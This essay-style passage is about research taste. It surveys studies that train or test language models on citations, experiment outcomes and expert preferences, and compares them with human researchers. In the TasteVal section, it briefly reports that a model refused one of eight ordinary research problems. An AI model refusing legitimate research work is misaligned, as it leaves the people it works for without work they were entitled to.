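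More data helps less than it would in a stable field. If the researcher also learns from colleagues and sees eight times as many outcomes in the same period, the typical error falls from about 13 points to 6.6. If the success rate were constant, four times as many outcomes would halve the error.

### Which lessons last

How many past projects a researcher should learn from depends on how quickly their lessons go out of date. If the success rate drifted by only a tenth of a percentage point per project, the researcher should average the last 56 projects, and the estimate would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Research taste may therefore be partly the ability to tell which lessons will stay true for longer.

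Some machine learning ideas lose their value within months. In *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, Kahn (2026) reports Hooker's complaint that carefully worded prompts often stop working when a new version of the model comes out. Advice to tune the baseline as carefully as the new method has lasted much longer. It was sound when researchers compared neural networks with support vector machines, and failure to follow it explained much of the apparent advantage of the newer alternatives to AdamW. The advice has lasted because the requirements for a fair comparison don't depend on the model.

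A preference for methods that improve with more computation has also lasted well. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference that found strong adherence to Sutton's principles. It also cites a study in which general methods for stabilising training did significantly better across a variety of tasks than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. The second study is better evidence because it compares how well methods perform, whereas researchers can follow a principle because it is fashionable.

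Even this lesson has conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the relationship between scale and performance as an observed regularity that has held across six orders of magnitude of model size but could break down. The report also notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model's technical gains matched the scaling laws.

Hooker thinks the returns from larger models are already shrinking. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* points to small models such as Llama-3 8B that outperform the much larger Falcon 180B. Llama-3 8B is also newer, so the comparison mostly shows how quickly training methods and data improved. Hooker made a narrower claim in a 2026 talk, *Gradient-Free Continual Learning*. She accepted that the leading models are still large but predicted that laboratories will not make them another four times larger with the current architecture,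 though she said a new architecture could change that.

A researcher can make a lesson last longer by recording the conditions under which it held. For example, it is probably still true of many tasks that support vector machines often beat neural networks when there are only a few thousand examples. Someone who remembered that condition, rather than only that neural networks don't work, would have had a reason to try them again when the much larger ImageNet dataset appeared in 2009.

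## What AI systems have learned from short-term signals

A person who finishes three projects a year sees too few outcomes to keep up with a fast-changing field. An AI model can train on records of hundreds of thousands of projects, nearly all of them carried out by others. If 1,000 copies of the model each run an experiment, a single training update can also use all 1,000 results. Human researchers learn from one another slowly, through papers and conversation.

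Samples this large remove most of the noise but none of the confounding. By the earlier formula for success rates, a learner with 360,000 outcomes for each of two kinds of project could detect the difference between success rates of 10% and 10.2%, but could not tell whether better ideas or richer laboratories had caused it. So what a model learns from a huge record depends on which signal the record contains and how long after the original choice that signal appeared.

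### Training a model on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models to predict which of two papers has more citations. They took 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv up to the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

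For each pair, training went through these steps:

1. The model reads both papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates.
2. It makes eight separate attempts, each time writing out its reasoning and then choosing a paper.
3. A program gives an attempt 1 point for choosing the more cited paper and 0 for choosing the other.
4. The program subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation.
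5. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.

Citations let a program check answers to a question of taste. If six of the model's eight attempts at a pair are right, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair.

Tong and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 new pairs with larger citation gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least 50%. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6%. The 11-pair difference could easily be luck, so a strong general model already had much of the ability that the smaller one gained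 from citations. GPT-5.4's training data may also have included text about some of these papers written after they became famous.

In a cleaner test on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1%. Accuracy also rose, from 69.6% to 81.4%, on 194 pairs of papers that the model can't have remembered because they were published after the untrained model's release.

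But Tong and colleagues counted these citations on 22 July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old. The result therefore shows that the model can predict early attention. The study, however, defines scientific taste in terms of all the citations a paper will ever receive, and citation rankings after one year are only weakly related to rankings after 31 years.

Older pairs of papers cover a longer forecast horizon. A paper from 2005 has had twenty years to collect citations, but the model has also been trained on twenty years of text that may mention it. A fair test of a ten-year forecast would require either a model trained on nothing from the past ten years, or a forecast made by a current model and checked in 2036.

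*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalises this kind of test. It gives a model the evidence available before a cut-off date, on a computer with no internet connection, and has it predict what happened afterwards, such as which of four papers from the same 2025 conference would get the most citations or which level of award a paper would receive. It calls these outcomes "semi-verifiable", because anyone can check a citation count but the count is an imperfect measure of the idea. The benchmark appeared in January 2026, so it too measures fairly early attention.

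### What the citation model may have learned

Tong and colleagues didn't show the model the authors' names, so it couldn't favour famous people directly. Authors' reputations could still have affected what it learned, because well-known groups may work on different topics or write better abstracts. The researchers therefore tested the model on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter, and on another 245 pairs with very similar topics. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on these tests, so prestige and broad topic don't explain all of the gain. Matching authors still doesn't remove the bias from fashionable methods or useful datasets, which could attract citations for reasons other than the value of the research.

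The model's training also carried over to other measures, though the tests were fairly easy. It picked the paper with the better review scores in 88.5% of ICLR pairs, but the two papers in each pair came from opposite ends of the range, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, a field missing from its training data, its accuracy rose by only 5.6 points to 70.6%, or nine more correct pairs.

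Abstracts are a more serious problem for choosing research directions because they usually report results. A model may predict citations correctly by rating abstracts that report large improvements more highly, but someone choosing a project doesn't have those results yet.

### Why TastyBench found much weaker results

*TastyBench* tested how well language models' judgments of research ideas predict citations when the models can't see the results. One model reduced each of 38 papers to a description of its core idea, and other models compared the ideas in pairs. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking and compared it with the papers' citation rates over their first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted these rates poorly, whichever way the researchers phrased the question.

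| | Tong and colleagues, 2025 papers | *TastyBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,808, from many fields | 38, on reinforcement learning for language models |
| Smallest gap between papers | 12 or 32 citations, depending on the field, and 50% | None |
| What the model read | Title and abstract | Core idea, without results |
| Time to collect citations | 7 to 19 months | 15 months |
| Training on citations | Yes | No |

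The horizons are too similar to explain the difference, but the size of the citation gap between paired papers explains some of it. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with citations on a suitable scale, and both are normally distributed, the judge will get about 67% of all pairs right, but about 80% of the third of pairs with the largest gaps. *TastyBench* made the task even harder by choosing only papers with at least 20 citations, all on one narrow topic.

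Models also seem to rank papers better when they see more of the text. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introduction and methods sections, which often discuss results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking. With only 38 papers, though, a random ranking could have a correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3.

*TastyBench* is closer to the decision a researcher faces, because nobody knows the results when choosing a project, but it is a small test of models not specially trained for the task. Training a model on hundreds of thousands of ideas with the results removed would combine the strengths of the two studies.

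### Using the citation model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues also used a smaller version of their judge to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. The second model wrote eight ideas for each paper, and the judge compared all 28 pairs. An idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

After training on 4,000 papers, the larger of two such models beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time, according to a panel of three other language models. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the model still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against a language model judge, and the citation data added less.

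Nobody carried out the ideas. In an earlier check, the panel had picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of pairs, but those were real papers whose abstracts described finished work, whereas a proposal can describe any result, achievable or not.

### Learning from the results of experiments

Language models' research ideas often look convincing but fail when people try them. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system to test such ideas automatically. One model proposes ideas in ordinary language, another writes the code, and a computer cluster runs the experiments and returns a score. The researchers used the system on two tasks: training a small language model faster, with a 25-minute limit per experiment, and improving the reinforcement learning of a model that solves mathematics problems.

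The first method tried was evolutionary search. In each round, the system tests 50 or 80 ideas. It then prompts the model for the next round's ideas, some combining the best earlier ones and others unlike anything tried so far, with the share of combinations gradually increasing. The model's parameters never change, so it learns only by reading the list of past results.

| | Starting method | Best from search | Best human |
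|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The mathematics result matched that of the best student in a Stanford course who had worked on the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it in the second round after the initial batch by finding that a simpler training formula worked better and then tuning its settings. On the other problem, search nearly halved the training time, but the result was still more than nine times slower than the human record in the NanoGPT speedrun. With the same number of ideas, search did much better than repeatedly asking the model for new ideas without showing it earlier results, so the model was using the feedback. But of the three models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over many rounds.

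Si and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, which does change the model's parameters. For the language model problem, they ran 128 ideas at a time, each on eight processors, and used all the results to update one model. Human researchers can't pool results this way. For the mathematics problem, they ran 256 ideas at a time. The average accuracy of these ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting ideas that failed to run as zero, but the best idea in each round did not get better.

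The model had learned to favor safe ideas. At the start, 51 of its 128 ideas for training the language model were versions of two simple changes. After 68 rounds, or about 8,700 experiments, the number had risen to 119 of 128. Ideas that took more thought tended to be more complicated, and their code failed more often.

The reward encouraged this because training favours ideas with a higher average reward. Suppose a simple idea always runs and scores 50%, while an ambitious one scores 65% when it runs, but runs only 40% of the time. Counting failed runs as zero, the ambitious idea earns an average reward of 26%, so training favours the simple one. A researcher looking for a breakthrough would prefer the ambitious idea, because one success is enough and the failures use only some computer time.

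The choice of reward was therefore part of the problem, and better coding would also have helped. The experiments gave fast, fairly direct feedback on whether an idea worked at small scale. But Si and colleagues did not test their best ideas on larger models, and a method that AI agents discovered at Anthropic had failed a similar test.

### Learning from experts' preferences

Researchers can judge a proposal before anyone runs an experiment. Baig and colleagues built a test from the opinions of AI safety researchers. They kept the 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

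Even a perfect judge could not score 100% on this test, because some of the researchers' choices must be wrong. If each pair has a right answer and researchers make errors independently, agreement of 77% implies that each is right about 87% of the time, which is also the score a perfect judge would get. A model that scores 60% would be right about 64% of the time. These figures are too high if the researchers share mistaken beliefs. Anthropic, which published the test, chose agreement between people as the main measure and looked for cases where people agree.

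Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others, and they often relied on shortcuts such as noticing which techniques a particular researcher liked.

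Individual preferences are worth learning if the aim is to help one person find projects they would enjoy. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven quantum computing researchers to compare 15 pairs of research directions each, then tried to predict each person's choices on ten more pairs. Their system scores every direction on six criteria, including novelty and generality. It starts with a general estimate of how much each criterion matters, then adjusts that estimate to fit the individual's 15 choices.

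The general view came from an unusual use of delayed feedback. During training, one model made predictions from the proposal alone. Another model used later evidence, such as follow-up work and citations, to write better rules for the first. The rules could refer only to the proposal's contents. In one comparison, access to later evidence raised the system's accuracy on general preferences from 53% to 67%. However, a panel of language models supplied the correct answers for that comparison, so the result doesn't show that the rules predict which research succeeds.

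The complete system scored 0.693 on the researchers' own choices, compared with 0.680 without personal adjustment. The score gives more weight to confident choices and requires the right answer in both orders of each pair. Over 70 test comparisons, the difference is roughly one choice, so the system learned very little about most of these people from 15 examples. However, for two researchers who had made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, the adjusted version recovered more of their disagreements than the unadjusted one.

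If two researchers choose different directions and one direction is more valuable, at least one of them chose badly. A system that predicts both choices perfectly will therefore reproduce a mistake. It could still be useful to a field that wants people to pursue different directions, but its accuracy is not evidence of which direction will pay off.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

Jaffe and Sherburn ran the experiments that each model chose instead of relying on opinion. Their test, TasteVal, has eight problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful requests. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate AI model writes the code and runs it on one processor, and the first model uses the resulting report to decide what to try next, with 40 hours of processor time available. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions with the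 same coding model, and their best attempt at each problem set the standard.

The main measure compares how long the expert and the model take to reach the final score of the weaker run. If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model passes it after 20, the model is twice as efficient. On the seven problems it did not refuse, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months.

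This is strong evidence of tactical taste. The scores came from real experiments, the separate coding model kept programming skill from deciding the result, and the problems were new, so models could not have memorised the answers. The standard was also demanding, because each model's average performance was compared with the best expert attempt.

The experts were still better at judging noise. In the strongest human runs among the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

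Models also depended on having a clear score. In versions of four problems that hid how submissions would be scored, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never tried these versions, so we can't tell whether people would have coped better. But a researcher choosing a direction usually has even less guidance, since part of the job is deciding what would count as progress.

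The winning runs didn't require much originality either. Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no major component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so this may reflect what people and models can do in 40 hours on one processor more than the limits of either.

TasteVal is weaker evidence about choosing a research direction, because its designers had already chosen problems on which 40 hours of work could make a difference. Someone picking a research problem has to guess whether that much work could make a difference and whether a solution would matter to anyone.

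Strategic taste (choosing problems) could improve along with tactical taste (choosing experiments). Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the gains they measured may be a by-product of models becoming generally more capable, since laboratories may not yet train for experimental taste directly. When they put their results into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress, the estimated chance that improvements in taste alone would keep AI research accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. That calculation assumes that models improve at choosing problems as fast as they improve at choosing experiments, and TasteVal does not test this assumption.
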